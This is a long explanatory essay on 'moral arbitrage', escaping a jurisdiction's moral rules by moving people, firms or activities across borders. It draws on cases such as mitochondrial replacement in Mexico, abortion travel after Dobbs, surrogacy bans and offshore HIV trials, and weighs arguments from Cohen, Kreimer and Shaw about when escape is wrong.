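# Moral arbitrage between jurisdictions: escaping rules by crossing borders, and what greater mobility does to the harm

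## What moral arbitrage is

Moral arbitrage means doing in one jurisdiction what another forbids on moral grounds. A jurisdiction is any territory or body with authority to make and enforce its own rules, such as a country, a US state or a special economic zone. To escape a rule, a person may travel or may send something else across the border, such as a factory, a company's legal seat or a computation. The home state is the jurisdiction whose rule the person escapes, and the destination state is the one where the activity takes place.

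A birth in April 2016 is a good example. A Jordanian couple had lost two children, one at six years and one at eight months, to Leigh syndrome. The disease can come from faulty mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, which a child inherits only from its mother. John Zhang, the head of a fertility clinic in New York, treated the couple with maternal spindle transfer, in which doctors move the chromosomes from the mother's egg into a donor's egg that has healthy mitochondria and no chromosomes of its own, and then fertilise it. In the United States, a clause in a federal spending bill stopped the Food and Drug Administration from considering any research application that involved an embryo with "a heritable genetic modification" (Palacios-González and Medina-Arellano, 2017, *Mitochondrial replacement techniques and Mexico's rule of law*). *Mitochondrial Replacement Techniques,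 Scientific Tourism, and the Global Politics of Science* reports that most observers expected the first such birth in Britain, because only Britain had passed a law to license the technique. But Zhang's clinic had a branch in Guadalajara, and the press quoted him as saying that the team went to Mexico because "there are no rules" there.

That account was too simple. In a later correction, Palacios-González and Medina-Arellano reported that the team had worked on the eggs in New York and shipped a frozen embryo to Guadalajara, where doctors transferred it to the mother. She then returned to New York to give birth. *Inherited regulation for advanced ARTs*, a comparison of how countries govern new reproductive techniques, reports that the clinic's ethics board in Mexico had approved the method, but no board in the United States had approved the New York work. Mexico did have rules, and before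 the New York detail came out, Palacios-González and Medina-Arellano had concluded that the team broke federal regulations there on assisted-fertilisation research.

### Why a rule stops at the border

Zhang had somewhere to go because a state's law mostly ends where its territory does. The US government can enforce its rules on a clinic in New York because it has inspectors, courts and police there. It has none in Guadalajara, and Mexican officials have no duty to enforce American rules. A state can write an extraterritorial rule, one that applies to conduct outside its territory, but states have tended to save these for acts that almost everyone condemns. *Undertaking Research in Other Countries*, an essay on scientists who work abroad, gave paedophilia and the making of chemical weapons as examples. It reported no known law of this kind at the time on human embryo research, a subject on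 which countries disagree.

### From financial arbitrage to regulatory arbitrage

The word "arbitrage" comes from finance, where it means buying something in one market and simultaneously selling it in another at a higher price. If a good sells for one dollar in one market and two in another, traders buy it in the first and sell it in the second. Their trades raise the low price and lower the high one, and they stop when the gap is too small to cover the cost of trading.

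Partnoy (2019), in *The Law of Two Prices*, considers price gaps caused by rules. Suppose a bank owns a share priced at $100 and regulators require it to hold extra capital against the share. If that capital costs the bank 1 percent, the share costs $101 in total. The bank could instead sign a derivative, a contract with the same payoff as the share. If the capital charge on the derivative is only half a percent, the same position costs $100.50. A gap will remain however many banks switch to the derivative, because trading doesn't change the regulation that causes it. Removing the gap takes a political decision.

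The same holds when the rule is a moral one. After one clinic gets round a prohibition, others can do the same until some legislature acts, which it might do by weakening its own rule to keep the business at home.

Regulatory arbitrage is the general name for arranging an activity so that it falls under the cheaper or laxer of two sets of rules. Murray (2026), in *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage*, traces the term to deregulation-era discussions of offshore finance, which is business that banks and investors book in a foreign centre, often for its lighter rules. The term caught on in writing about financial regulation in the 1980s, according to Murray's (2025) doctoral thesis on its history, *White shoes in gray areas*, and spread much further after the financial crisis of 2007–08.

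Two definitions have been influential among lawyers. Partnoy's, from 1997, covers financial transactions designed specifically to cut costs or make profits from differences between regulations or laws. Victor Fleischer's, from 2010, covers manipulating the structure of a deal to exploit "a gap between the economic substance of a transaction and its regulatory treatment". Partnoy's definition depends on a difference between two rules, while Fleischer's depends on a mismatch between what a deal is and how the law classifies it. Many such mismatches can arise within a single country's tax code.

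Later writers have stretched the term. Minhat, Abdullah and Dzolkarnaini (2019), in *Regulatory arbitrage in relation to international human rights*, use it to explain why states violate human rights. Knoll (2008), in *The Ancient Roots of Modern Financial Innovation*, looks for its early history in the ancient world. Murray objects to treating regulatory arbitrage as legal avoidance of every kind since time immemorial, arguing that this encourages a fatalist belief that all regulation is futile. Knoll's and Murray's histories are compatible, since a practice can be far older than its name. But Murray has a point that economics and technology spread a calculating attitude to compliance from the edges of the economy to its centre.

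### Four conditions

Moral arbitrage is narrower than regulatory arbitrage. Two labels make it easier to define. The regulated party is the person or firm whom a rule restrains, which in the 2016 case was Zhang's clinic. The protected party is the person, animal or group whom the rule exists to protect, which there would be the child and, if the child were a girl, her descendants. An act is moral arbitrage when:

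1. two jurisdictions differ on a rule;
2. the rule expresses a moral constraint or protects someone;
3. an actor can choose which jurisdiction's rule applies; and
4. the actor makes that choice in order to avoid the constraint.

Moral arbitrage requires two jurisdictions, so not all regulatory arbitrage qualifies. *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* (Pollman, 2019) defines regulatory arbitrage as structuring activity to take advantage of gaps or differences in laws. One of its examples is Uber, which organises its affairs so that its drivers do not count as employees, presumably to avoid the obligations that employment law imposes to protect workers. This is not moral arbitrage, because Uber uses a distinction within one body of law and does not leave a home state. Another of the paper's examples does qualify. Facebook changed its terms and conditions so that less of its users' data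 would fall under Europe's strict privacy laws. The change affected which jurisdiction's laws protected the users, even though nothing visible moved.

Currency trading often lacks the moral element. If a state charges a fee on domestic trades in foreign currency, one price forms at home and another offshore, and a trader who deals offshore avoids the fee. If the fee exists only to raise revenue, avoiding it doesn't deprive anyone of a protection. Many financial rules do protect people, such as depositors, so the moral element depends on what the particular rule is for.

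Before 1995, Finns had a reason to buy alcohol abroad but little opportunity. To reduce drinking, Finland sells most alcohol through a state monopoly and taxes it heavily, while neighbouring Estonia has lower taxes and looser rules. *Toward a General Theory of Regulatory Arbitrage* (Gloukhovtsev, Schouten and Mattila, 2018) describes how Finnish customs let travellers bring home only a limited amount free of tax, and only after a minimum time abroad. Finland joined the European Union in 1995 and had to phase out those limits by 2004, the year Estonia joined. In 2015 Finns personally imported over 70 million litres of alcoholic drinks, more than twice what they bought in Finnish bars and restaurants, and the great majority came from quick round trips to Estonia. These trips are a mild form of moral arbitrage, and an unusual one, because the people the rules restrict are largely the people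 they protect.

Motive is the hardest condition to establish. *Implementation of data protection laws in the European Union and in California* reports that clinical trials moved to countries with weaker data protection after the new laws came in, and that some went to wealthy places such as Hong Kong. The paper presents the laws as the suspected cause but acknowledges that this cannot be directly proved. A sponsor that chose Hong Kong for its hospitals, and would have gone there anyway, was not trying to escape the laws. A workable test is whether the actor would have gone even without the rule at home. Zhang already had a clinic in Guadalajara, so he might have gone there anyway, but he reportedly gave the lack of rules as his reason.

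### What it is easy to confuse with

Unlike smuggling, which breaks the law of the place where it happens, moral arbitrage relies on the destination state's law allowing the act. It can be surprisingly hard to know whether it does. Mexico had no rule specifically about mitochondrial replacement. A clinic may take this to mean that the procedure is allowed and still break a more general regulation, which is what Palacios-González and Medina-Arellano think happened. If they are right, the Guadalajara transfer was attempted as arbitrage but broke Mexican law. Partnoy has a similar worry about finance. He wants scholars to stop describing regulatory arbitrage as "perfectly legal" and to ask whether the people involved reasonably believed that their transaction deserved the lighter treatment.

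A regulated party can also stay where it is and argue for changing the rules. In *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*, Stein (2026) reports on Origin Genomics, a New York startup that is testing a way to repair disease-causing genes in human embryos and says it may be time to reconsider the ban. The firm is not practising arbitrage as long as it obeys the ban while making that case.

Tax planning is closer to moral arbitrage, and many people find it immoral. *The morality and tax avoidance* quotes Margaret Hodge, who chaired a British parliamentary inquiry into the subject, pressing an accountancy firm about the "spectrum of planning, avoidance, evasion". Critics usually complain that the taxpayer has not contributed a fair share. But an ordinary tax leaves the taxed activity lawful, so a company that shifts its profits abroad is not doing anything there that its home state thinks nobody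 should do. Finland's alcohol taxes are a mixed case, because they raise revenue and are also supposed to stop people drinking.

Firms buy from abroad for many innocent reasons. A country has a comparative advantage in a good when it can make it at a lower cost, relative to the other things it could make, than its trading partners can. Skills, climate and natural resources all produce such advantages. Weak protection for workers or rivers can also lower prices, and a good's price doesn't show which of these made it cheap. *The International Organization of Production in the Regulatory Void* tries to separate the two in industry data. Where "unethical" production would save an industry a lot of money, its firms are more likely to buy from independent foreign suppliers than to own the production themselves. The pattern is strongest for supplies from low-regulation countries, and it holds after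 allowing for the established reasons to outsource. The study is exploratory and covers industries, not the intentions of individual firms, but it suggests that some apparent comparative advantage comes from the money saved by producing unethically.

People can practise moral arbitrage without holding any doctrine, including moral relativism, the view that right and wrong depend on the society one is in. *Undertaking Research in Other Countries* discusses an Australian scientist who goes to Britain to do research that is lawful there but not allowed in Australia. Whether it is ethical to go there to avoid the constraints at home is a further question, and "other countries, other customs" is one possible answer. The four conditions don't settle that question, or whether the home country's rule was a good one.

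Research ethics has an established term for a similar practice, "ethics dumping". According to *Analysis of ethics dumping and proposed solutions*, the term dates from the European Union's Horizon 2020 research programme in 2013. The European Commission uses it for research that European organisations conduct outside the EU in ways Europe would not accept. The name comes from trade, where dumping is a form of predatory pricing. *Ethics dumping in artificial intelligence* describes the practice as usually moving from a privileged setting to one with weaker governance. Moral arbitrage has no fixed direction, and it must be deliberate, whereas researchers can engage in ethics dumping by accident because they don't know the place where they are working.

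### Quiggin's different use of the phrase

"Moral arbitrage" is not an established term. Writers on the cross-border practice mostly call it regulatory, legal or jurisdictional arbitrage. The economist John Quiggin used the phrase in *Moral arbitrage* (2009), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, to mean switching between ethical theories to justify an act. His example was a supporter of the Iraq war who judges their own stand against dictatorship by the character it displays, as a virtue ethicist would. The supporter judges the enemy's crimes by the duty to punish them, as a deontologist would, but excuses their own leaders' crimes because doing otherwise would have bad results, as a consequentialist would. By using whichever theory best suits each part of the case, the supporter reaches a conclusion that none of the theories would support by itself.

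One commenter, Chris Bertram, objected that a person in bad faith can manipulate a single theory just as well, for instance by emphasizing long-term or short-term consequences as it suits them. In a later comment, Quiggin narrowed the claim, saying that the trouble comes from principles that let people judge an act by its consequences while giving different consequences different weights.

Moral arbitrage in Quiggin's sense involves shifting the argument without moving the act, whereas the jurisdictional kind involves moving the act itself. The two can look alike, though. Zhang's team did one step in New York and another in Guadalajara, and it is doubtful that either country's law would have allowed the whole procedure.

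### What moves, and where the harm lands

People can travel to another jurisdiction, as a patient might for treatment or a scientist for an experiment. A firm can move its legal seat without moving its staff, or move production by building a plant abroad or contracting with a foreign supplier. People can also send money and data across a border while staying at home, or run a program on a machine in another country. Mobility is how cheaply and quickly people, firms, production, money, data or computation can change jurisdiction, and it differs greatly between them.

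An activity permitted in one place can cause harm in another. Such harm is a spillover. In 2008 traders in the London office of a subsidiary of AIG, the American insurance group, brought the parent company close to collapse with trades that were largely beyond the reach of US regulators. Whatever AIG's reasons for trading from London, American taxpayers faced a bill that Riles (2016), in *Managing Regulatory Arbitrage*, puts at $182 billion.

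## When escaping a home rule is wrong

An act can meet the four conditions for moral arbitrage whether or not it is wrong. A couple who marry abroad because their own state forbids the match meet them, and so does a man who flies to a country with a lower age of consent to have sex with a child. Whether an escape is wrong depends heavily on who bears the harm.

Sometimes escaping a home rule harms only the traveller. The Finns who fetched cheap alcohol from Estonia, for example, mostly drank it themselves. In such cases the home state's objection is paternalistic, and it is hard to justify against an adult who understood the risk and took the trouble to leave.

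Other trips harm someone from home who had no say in them, such as a girl whose parents take her abroad for genital cutting. She has as strong a claim to protection there as she had at home.

The harm can also fall on people in the destination state, such as research subjects or surrogate mothers. Their own government's permission for the act carries some moral weight if they had a real say in its laws and a decent alternative to taking part, but much less if they had neither.

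Some harm can reach people everywhere. Suppose a laboratory moves its work on a dangerous virus to a country with lax safety rules. That country can accept the risk for its own people, but it has no authority to accept it for the rest of the world. It may also accept the risk too readily, because it gains the jobs while outsiders bear most of the risk.

This sorting works best when people agree about who is harmed, and they don't agree about abortion. Someone who believes a fetus is a person will put abortion travel in the same class as genital cutting, while someone who doesn't may see no victim. Much of the writing on travel for medical treatment is about what a state should do when people disagree in this way.

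### Cohen's case for punishing citizens who go abroad

I. Glenn Cohen, a law professor at Harvard, has made the most detailed argument that states should often punish their citizens for things they did lawfully elsewhere. In *Circumvention Tourism*, Cohen (2012) defines the title term as travel abroad for a medical service that is legal there but a crime at home. His cases are genital cutting, abortion, reproductive technology and assisted suicide. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that the home country's ban is lawful and morally sound, and asks how that country should treat citizens who go abroad to avoid it.

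He reads international law as allowing, but not requiring, a country to apply these bans to its citizens abroad, which leaves open whether it should.

Cohen imagines a country called Murder Island, whose laws are like those of the United States except that murder is legal. Two Americans, Ben and John, visit the island, and Ben stabs John to death. Cohen expects nearly everyone to agree that the United States should make this a crime, even if the islanders permit murder for sincere religious reasons, or want Americans to come and kill each other there. If so, a state need not always defer to the law of the place where an act happened.

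Cohen attributes much of the strength of this intuition to a "double coincidence of citizenship", meaning that the killer and the victim are both citizens of the home country. Ben enjoys American protection when he travels, so it is fair to ask him to obey American law on murder. If he objected, he could have given up his citizenship. John has a claim to the same protection, and the United States can exempt Ben only by taking it away from John. Cohen also argues that it is unfair for a state to let people escape its law by travelling, because this exempts only those who can afford the trip.

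He allows three exceptions, even for murder:

- **Retaliation.** If Murder Island had nuclear weapons and credibly threatened to use them, the United States should probably leave Ben alone. The more serious the crime, the larger the threat has to be.
- **The safety valve.** Suppose a rich minority likes murder and puts up with the ban at home only because it can visit the island, where 100 Americans die each year. If Congress closed that route, the minority would get the whole ban repealed and 1,000 would die. Anyone who wants fewer murders should then leave the route open.
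- **Peripheral differences.** Two countries may both punish murder but disagree about whether people attacked in their own homes must try to retreat before they use deadly force. That is a disagreement about how to pursue a shared aim, and the home state has good reason to tolerate it.

Cohen also considers the complaint that a rule puts citizens at a competitive disadvantage abroad. He takes it seriously for wage and hours laws, since a factory owner who must pay American wages overseas may lose business to local firms. But a murderer would get no sympathy for complaining that the rule put him at a disadvantage to the islanders. The complaint has force only to the extent that the home state considers the activity itself acceptable.

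Cohen thinks genital cutting is the real case closest to Murder Island, because it does serious bodily harm to a child who, in his example, is a citizen like her parents. Abortion is harder, because it is unclear whether a fetus can be a citizen, so he changes the Murder Island story to have Ben kill a stateless man. He thinks most people would still want the United States to punish Ben, though its interest in doing so is somewhat weaker. He concludes that a country that bans abortion because it considers the act close to murder should also punish citizens who travel abroad for one.

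Cohen says the conclusion is conditional. It is a problem for a legislator who calls abortion murder but is content to let women go abroad for it. It gives no reason to punish anyone if the reader thinks the ban itself is wrong.

### Kreimer and the case for letting people go

Twenty years earlier, Seth Kreimer had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the American states. In *The Law of Choice and Choice of Law* (1992), he argues that a state may not forbid its citizens to do things in another state that are legal there. One of his main reasons is that the people who framed the Constitution and the Fourteenth Amendment did not expect states to regulate conduct outside their borders. The other is that Americans are citizens of the whole country, and a state that blocks their access to what is lawful elsewhere in it breaks up the union.

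In a follow-up essay, which Cohen quotes, Kreimer attacked the idea that people agree to be bound by their home state's law wherever they go. A poor woman may stay in Mississippi because she can't leave her family and job. And if she owes respect to Mississippi's laws because its institutions are just, she owes the same respect to California's when she is there, so the theory doesn't settle which state's judgment she should follow.

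Cohen replies that the first point proves too much, because the same woman can't easily leave the United States either, and nobody thinks this frees her from its law on murder. He largely concedes the second point for states within a federation. Being a Pennsylvanian is a weaker tie than being an American, and Pennsylvania can't protect its people in California as the United States can protect them in Mexico. A federation may also want its states to try different rules until the national government settles the matter. Cohen and Kreimer therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest, since Cohen is writing about countries and Kreimer about states within one.

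The bioethicist Guido Pennings has defended travel between countries too. Cohen, who rejects Pennings's view, describes it as allowing the majority to have its law at home so long as the minority can live by its own morality elsewhere. Pennings calls letting people go "the absolute minimum of respect for their moral autonomy", and thinks it keeps the peace between groups who would otherwise fight over the law.

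Cohen finds this arbitrary. A state that followed it would have to be just sure enough that fetuses are persons to ban abortion at home, but not quite sure enough to ban it for citizens abroad. But legislatures do compromise in ways that no single member would defend. Cohen notes that they write exceptions into a ban or spend little on enforcing it. He grants that tolerating travel can serve the same purpose, though he calls it unappetizing.

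There is little evidence on whether travel acts as a safety valve that helps restrictive laws survive. Cohen offers two plausible examples. Until 1967 adultery was the only ground for divorce in New York, and he suspects the law lasted so long because influential people could get divorced in Mexico. Quebec's ban on private insurance for publicly covered treatment may have lasted for a similar reason, since the wealthy could go abroad for care. He also points out that travel could have the opposite effect, because people who have seen a permissive system at work may come home less willing to support a ban.

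### Whether the home rule was right

These arguments are meant to show who may punish a traveller without first settling whether the traveller did anything wrong. Shaw (2022), in *The Flaw in Formalist Accounts of Circumvention Tourism*, argues that this can't be done, because whether a state should punish someone depends too much on the morality of the treatment and of the ban. He calls such accounts "formalist" and counts Cohen's and Pennings's among them.

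In 1958, for example, Richard Loving, who was white, and Mildred Jeter, who was not, left Virginia to marry in Washington, D.C., because Virginia banned interracial marriage. Virginia also made it a crime for couples to leave the state to evade the ban and then return to live there. A court convicted the Lovings and suspended their one-year prison sentences on condition that they leave Virginia for 25 years. The US Supreme Court overturned the convictions in 1967.

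The Lovings' trip meets all four conditions for moral arbitrage, since Virginia defended its ban as a matter of morality. Yet hardly anyone now thinks the Lovings did wrong. Cohen doesn't have to defend Virginia, because he assumes that the home ban is justified. But then whether escaping a ban is wrong depends mostly on whether the ban is justified, which is close to Shaw's point.

People who flee persecution are in the same position. Some states punish religious conversion, or sex between men, and say this upholds public morals. A convert who leaves to worship freely is escaping a moral rule by crossing a border. Under the 1951 Refugee Convention, states have agreed not to send refugees back to places where their life or freedom would be in danger for reasons such as their religion or political opinions. Most readers will think the convert is right to go, and that the home state would commit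 a second wrong by punishing the escape.

Shaw seems right about the traveller. His answer is less useful to governments that disagree, because each already believes its own rule is correct, as Virginia's legislators did in 1958. People who can't agree on the moral question still need a way to decide whose law applies, and Kreimer offers one for a federation. The two views are compatible. A woman may do nothing wrong by travelling, and even if she does, her state may lack the authority to punish her.

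### Abortion travel since 2022

The question Kreimer had written about became urgent in June 2022, when the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. By the end of 2025, 13 states had banned abortion with only limited exceptions.

The Guttmacher Institute, a research organisation that supports abortion rights, estimates that about 170,000 people crossed a state line for an abortion in 2023, 154,000 in 2024 and 142,000 in 2025. In 2025, 62,000 of these travellers came from states with total bans, compared with 19,000 to 25,000 a year from the same states between 2013 and 2020.

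Travel fell because pills increasingly replaced it. Clinicians in other states prescribed pills by video, phone or online for 91,000 abortions in total-ban states in 2025, up from 74,000 the year before. Nationwide, clinicians provided about 1,126,000 abortions in 2025, the most since 2009. These totals leave out pills that people got without an American clinician, so the true number is higher.

The bans, then, have not reduced the national total. Kreimer's article includes a similar forecast from 1988, in which the legal scholar John Kaplan predicted that ending the right to abortion would cut the number of abortions only slightly, and that the cut would fall on women too poor to travel. Kreimer added those who were young, uninformed or dependent on others. The pattern was already visible before *Roe v. Wade* established the right in 1973. About 40 percent of women who had a legal abortion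 in 1972 had it outside their home state. In one set of figures Kreimer cites, 87 percent of the women who came to New York from elsewhere for an abortion were white, compared with 45 percent of New York's own patients.

Similar people struggle to travel now. Yellowhammer Fund, an Alabama charity whose clients all had low incomes, used to pay for bus and plane tickets and help with lodging and childcare. The head of an Alabama clinic estimated that more than half of the people who asked it for help finding an out-of-state abortion had limited formal education, and that many lacked reliable internet access. Florida bans abortion after six weeks. Past that point, the closest in-person care for a girl there who is under 18 and can't involve a parent is in Washington, D.C., according to a second Guttmacher Institute report, from July 2026. The report also found that abortion funds gave almost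 $15 million in practical support to more than 25,000 people in 2025.

These facts support Cohen's complaint that an escape by travel favours people with money, but they don't show what to do about it. Pennings finds the complaint odd when it comes from supporters of a ban, since without the ban nobody would need to travel. Cohen replies that a state which thinks abortion is wrong would like to prevent all of it, and that letting only the rich escape adds unfairness to the wrong. Both positions are consistent, because access could be made equal either by repealing the ban or by extending it to people who travel.

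Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, tried to extend the state's abortion ban beyond its borders by threatening to prosecute people who helped women get abortions elsewhere. He relied partly on an 1896 law against conspiring in Alabama to do something outside the state that would be a crime inside it. Yellowhammer Fund closed its abortion fund, and clinics stopped answering questions about care in other states. In March 2025 the US District Court for the Middle District of Alabama ruled in *Yellowhammer Fund v. Attorney General of Alabama Steve Marshall* that a state may not stop people from going to another state for conduct that is lawful there, which is Kreimer's position, and extended the same protection to people who help them go.

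Texas had used a different method in 2021 with Senate Bill 8, which lets any private person sue anyone who performs or assists an abortion after cardiac activity is detectable, for at least $10,000. The law applies only where the provider holds a Texas licence, but Idaho and Oklahoma passed versions without such a limit. *Comity and Clawback Statutes After S.B. 8*, a note in the Texas Law Review, finds that the Supreme Court's decisions set few clear limits on how far a state's law can reach. Under present doctrine, a state mostly needs to show a legitimate interest in what happens elsewhere, and Texas claims one in the health of its residents and in fetal life.

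Other states have responded with shield laws, under which they protect their own clinicians, for example by refusing to cooperate with another state's investigation. *Comity and Clawback Statutes After S.B. 8* describes a bolder version called a clawback law. Suppose a Texan wins $10,000 from a doctor over an abortion that was legal in Connecticut, where the doctor performed it. The doctor can then sue in Connecticut to recover the $10,000 and legal costs. Britain used the same device to protect its companies from American antitrust judgments. Clawback laws are a mild and quite ordinary form of retaliation, so Cohen's exception for retaliation is less remote than the example of an island with nuclear weapons made it seem.

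Eight states now extend their shield laws to clinicians who send abortion pills to patients in states with bans. This is harder to defend on Kreimer's terms than travel is. A woman who goes from Texas to New Mexico has her abortion where it is legal. But when a doctor in New York mails pills to Louisiana, the doctor acts in New York and the patient takes the pills in Louisiana. Both states can claim that the act took place on their territory, so a rule that the law of the place governs no longer settles which state's law applies.

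In September 2026, Louisiana, Arkansas and Alabama asked the Supreme Court to hear a case against the abortion shield laws of New York, Massachusetts and California. Their *Motion for Leave to File Bill of Complaint* calls the dispute "one of the most serious interstate aggressions in our Nation's history". New York's attorney general, Letitia James, answered that the three states want to impose their abortion bans on New York (Associated Press, 2026, *3 GOP states go to US Supreme Court*). States acting alone have had difficulty enforcing their bans. Louisiana and Texas brought cases against doctors in New York and California, but officials there have refused to cooperate, and in November 2026 Texas dropped lawsuits meant to stop out-of-state providers from mailing abortion pills to its residents (Runnels, 2026, *Texas drops abortion pill suits against out-of-state providers*).

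### Assisted dying, surrogacy and child sex tourism

Assisted dying differs from Murder Island because the person the law protects doesn't want the protection. One of Cohen's examples is a woman from Connecticut with a fatal nerve disease whose brother helps her travel to a Swiss clinic to end her life. Cohen still thinks a country that bans assisted suicide should usually apply the ban to such trips. This is one of his less persuasive conclusions if the ban is meant to protect the patient from her own choice, but it is stronger if the ban is meant to protect other patients, for example from pressure by relatives.

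England compromised by keeping its ban on helping someone to die while giving families some idea of when they might be prosecuted. The offence dates from 1961 and carries a maximum sentence of 14 years. Debbie Purdy, who had multiple sclerosis, wanted to know whether her husband would be charged if he went with her to Switzerland. She argued that if he might be, she would have to go sooner, while she could still travel alone. In 2009 the country's highest court ordered the chief prosecutor to publish the factors that would guide such decisions. Under the policy published in 2010, a clear and settled decision by the person who died and a helper motivated wholly by compassion both weigh against prosecution. Purdy's argument also points to a harm that defenders of the safety valve tend to overlook. If sick people can lawfully get help to die only abroad, they may die earlier than they would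 have chosen to.

In 2004 Italy banned surrogacy, an arrangement in which a woman carries a child for someone else to raise. In October 2024 its parliament extended the ban to Italian citizens who use surrogacy abroad, with penalties of up to two years in prison and fines of €600,000 to €1 million. The ban covers every form of surrogacy, so it treats an unpaid arrangement between friends in Canada the same as a commercial one in a poor country.

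A surrogacy ban may be meant to protect the surrogate mother, who is usually a citizen of the destination state. Cohen thinks it then matters whether she has a say in how her own country is governed. A Canadian woman can vote for politicians who would change Canada's surrogacy law, so Italy needs a good reason to overrule a choice that her country lets her make. Italy's reason is stronger where poverty leaves women with few alternatives or where brokers mislead them. Italy could instead say that it is protecting the child, who will probably grow up in Italy, but imprisoning the parents is a poor way to protect a child who has already been born. Cohen supports extending bans on reproductive technology only "to a lesser extent" than the others.

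Laws against child sex tourism meet with far less opposition, although they reach just as far. The US PROTECT Act of 2003 makes it a crime for Americans to travel abroad and have illegal sex with a minor, whatever the child's nationality. The offender and the victim are often citizens of different countries, so the double coincidence of citizenship is missing, but few people think that this weakens the case for the law. The case rests on the seriousness of the harm and a nearly universal view that the act is wrong and that children can't consent to it. There is more disagreement about borderline cases. Cohen imagines an American who has sex with a 16-year-old in a country where the age of consent is 16, when the American age is 18. He would ask what the home law is for. If it exists to protect 16-year-olds from harm, the two countries disagree about whether the act is wrong, and the home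 state has reason to apply its own rule.

Buying an organ abroad also harms people in the destination state, but it is often not moral arbitrage in the strict sense, because the sale tends to be illegal there too and the buyer relies on weak enforcement. International rules are also weak. According to *Cross-Border Quest*, a study of the law on transplant tourism, the World Health Assembly has asked states to protect vulnerable groups from the trade but has not prohibited patients from buying organs abroad. The 2008 Declaration of Istanbul condemns the practice, but transplant professionals wrote it to guide their own profession.

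### Research where protections are weaker

In ethics dumping, the harm falls on research subjects in the destination state. The dispute that most shaped the rules was about HIV. Buying data and labour for AI systems in poorer countries raises similar questions.

In 1994 a trial in the United States and France showed that zidovudine (AZT) could cut the share of infected mothers who passed HIV to their babies from about 25 percent to 8 percent. Mothers started taking the drug months before birth and received it by intravenous drip during labour, and their newborns took it for six weeks. This regimen soon became standard care in the United States. The drugs alone cost about $800 per mother and child, far more than most poor countries could pay, so researchers wanted to know whether a shorter course would work.

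One of the trials took place in Bangkok, where Thailand's health ministry worked with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. From 1996, doctors enrolled 397 pregnant women with HIV. Half took AZT tablets from the 36th week of pregnancy and during labour, and the other half took a placebo. All received infant formula so they would not pass on the virus by breastfeeding. About 9 percent of the babies in the AZT group became infected, compared with 19 percent (37 babies) in the placebo group.

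An American ethics board would not have approved the placebo group in the United States, because a proven treatment existed. Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe, of the consumer group Public Citizen, made this objection in 1997 to the Bangkok study and others like it. They argued that researchers should have compared the short course with the long one. The heads of the American health agencies replied that the women would have received no AZT outside the trial, so the placebo made nobody worse off. They also said that a placebo group would show quickly and clearly whether the short course was better than nothing, which health ministries in poor countries needed to know.

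The defence is a serious one. The trial gave a useful answer within two years, and Thai officials had helped to plan it. The researchers would probably have gone abroad even without the rule at home, because their question was about places that couldn't afford the American treatment. That makes Bangkok a doubtful case of moral arbitrage. But "no worse off" is a low standard for a sponsor that could have paid for the drug. It would permit almost anything in a place with no health care, and the poorer the subjects were, the less a researcher would owe them. The researchers could also have learned something without a placebo, as another team in Thailand did by comparing longer and shorter courses of AZT. That team dropped the shortest course when an early analysis showed that it worked less well.

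A plan from 2001 looks much more like deliberate escape. Discovery Laboratories, an American company, proposed a trial in Latin America of a drug for premature babies with a dangerous lung condition. Some of the babies would get a placebo, although effective drugs were already on sale. Regulators considered such a trial unethical in the United States. After Public Citizen protested, the company dropped the placebo group.

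In 2000, the World Medical Association revised its Declaration of Helsinki, the best-known code for medical research. Under the new text, researchers should test a new treatment against the best current one, and use a placebo only where no proven treatment exists. Two years later the association added a note that allowed placebos for compelling scientific reasons, which weakened the restriction critics had won.

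A later code, the Global Code of Conduct for Research in Resource-Poor Settings, deals with the border more directly. It came out of an EU-funded project in 2018, and the European Commission adopted it for research it funds. Under the code, researchers should not do in a poorer country what a rich one would prohibit or severely restrict. Local conditions can justify an exception, but the researchers must explain it openly and get agreement from local people. The Bangkok team could have argued for such an exception, but Discovery Laboratories would have struggled to do so.

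### "Someone worse would do it"

People who escape a rule often say that the activity will happen anyway, and that it is better for a careful actor to do it than a careless one. A clinic might say this about an untested treatment, or a drug company about a trial. This is sometimes true, since a firm with good safety practices that takes over a badly run factory may well save lives.

The excuse works only if the careful actor displaces the careless one, and opening a careful clinic doesn't necessarily keep a careless one out. Suppose a careful clinic would injure 4 patients a year and a careless rival 10. If *p* is the probability that opening the careful clinic keeps the rival out, the expected change in annual injuries is 4 − 10*p*, so injuries are expected to fall only if *p* is above 0.4. If the rival opens anyway and finds its own patients, the careful clinic adds 4 injuries a year.

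People who use the excuse are also poor judges of whether it is true, because they profit from believing it. The rival may be saying the same about them. If two companies each enter a market because each believes the other would be worse, at least one of them is mistaken, and both might have stayed out under a common rule.

Even if someone else really would have done the harm, that may not excuse doing it. Ben can't excuse himself for stabbing John on Murder Island by showing that an islander was about to do it more painfully. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave a less violent example in 1973. George, a chemist who needs work, is offered a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. He objects to such research, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man who will pursue it with more zeal. A strict consequentialist would tell him to accept. Williams thought it also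 matters that George himself would be doing the work, against convictions he has built his life around.

How far the existence of a worse offender excuses an act depends on the kind of harm. It is no defence when the act directly violates a particular person, as in murder or the abuse of a child. When the act adds a small risk to a large population, the total harm matters more, and a careful actor who displaces a careless one has a reasonable case. But the careful actor needs evidence that the rival exists, would have gone ahead, and will now stop.

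## What can move between jurisdictions, and when moving pays

Most people and firms that dislike a rule stay and obey it, because leaving would be too difficult or expensive. How difficult or expensive it is depends on what has to cross the border, which depends on what makes the rule apply. A rule about surgery applies where the surgeon operates and a rule about cages applies where the hens live, but much of company law applies wherever the company has its legal seat.

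### Five ways to move

A person who travels pays for tickets, lodging and time off work, and then goes home. Travelling lets people escape rules about acts, such as whom they may marry, what treatment they may have or what experiment they may run, but not rules that apply after they return, as the Lovings found in Virginia. States can also make travel more expensive. Finland's minimum stay abroad raised the cost of alcohol trips, and the trips grew after the rule ended. Gloukhovtsev and colleagues cite an estimate that these trips cost the Finnish government €164 million in tax in 2014.

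Relocating a firm costs far more. The firm needs new premises, some staff will refuse to go, and it may end up far from its customers and partners. In return, it escapes rules on how it hires and treats people and what work it may do on its premises. Many firms move only the part that the rule affects. Microsoft and Amazon, for example, avoided strict US laws on foreign labour by opening large offices in Vancouver, a short drive from their headquarters in Washington State.

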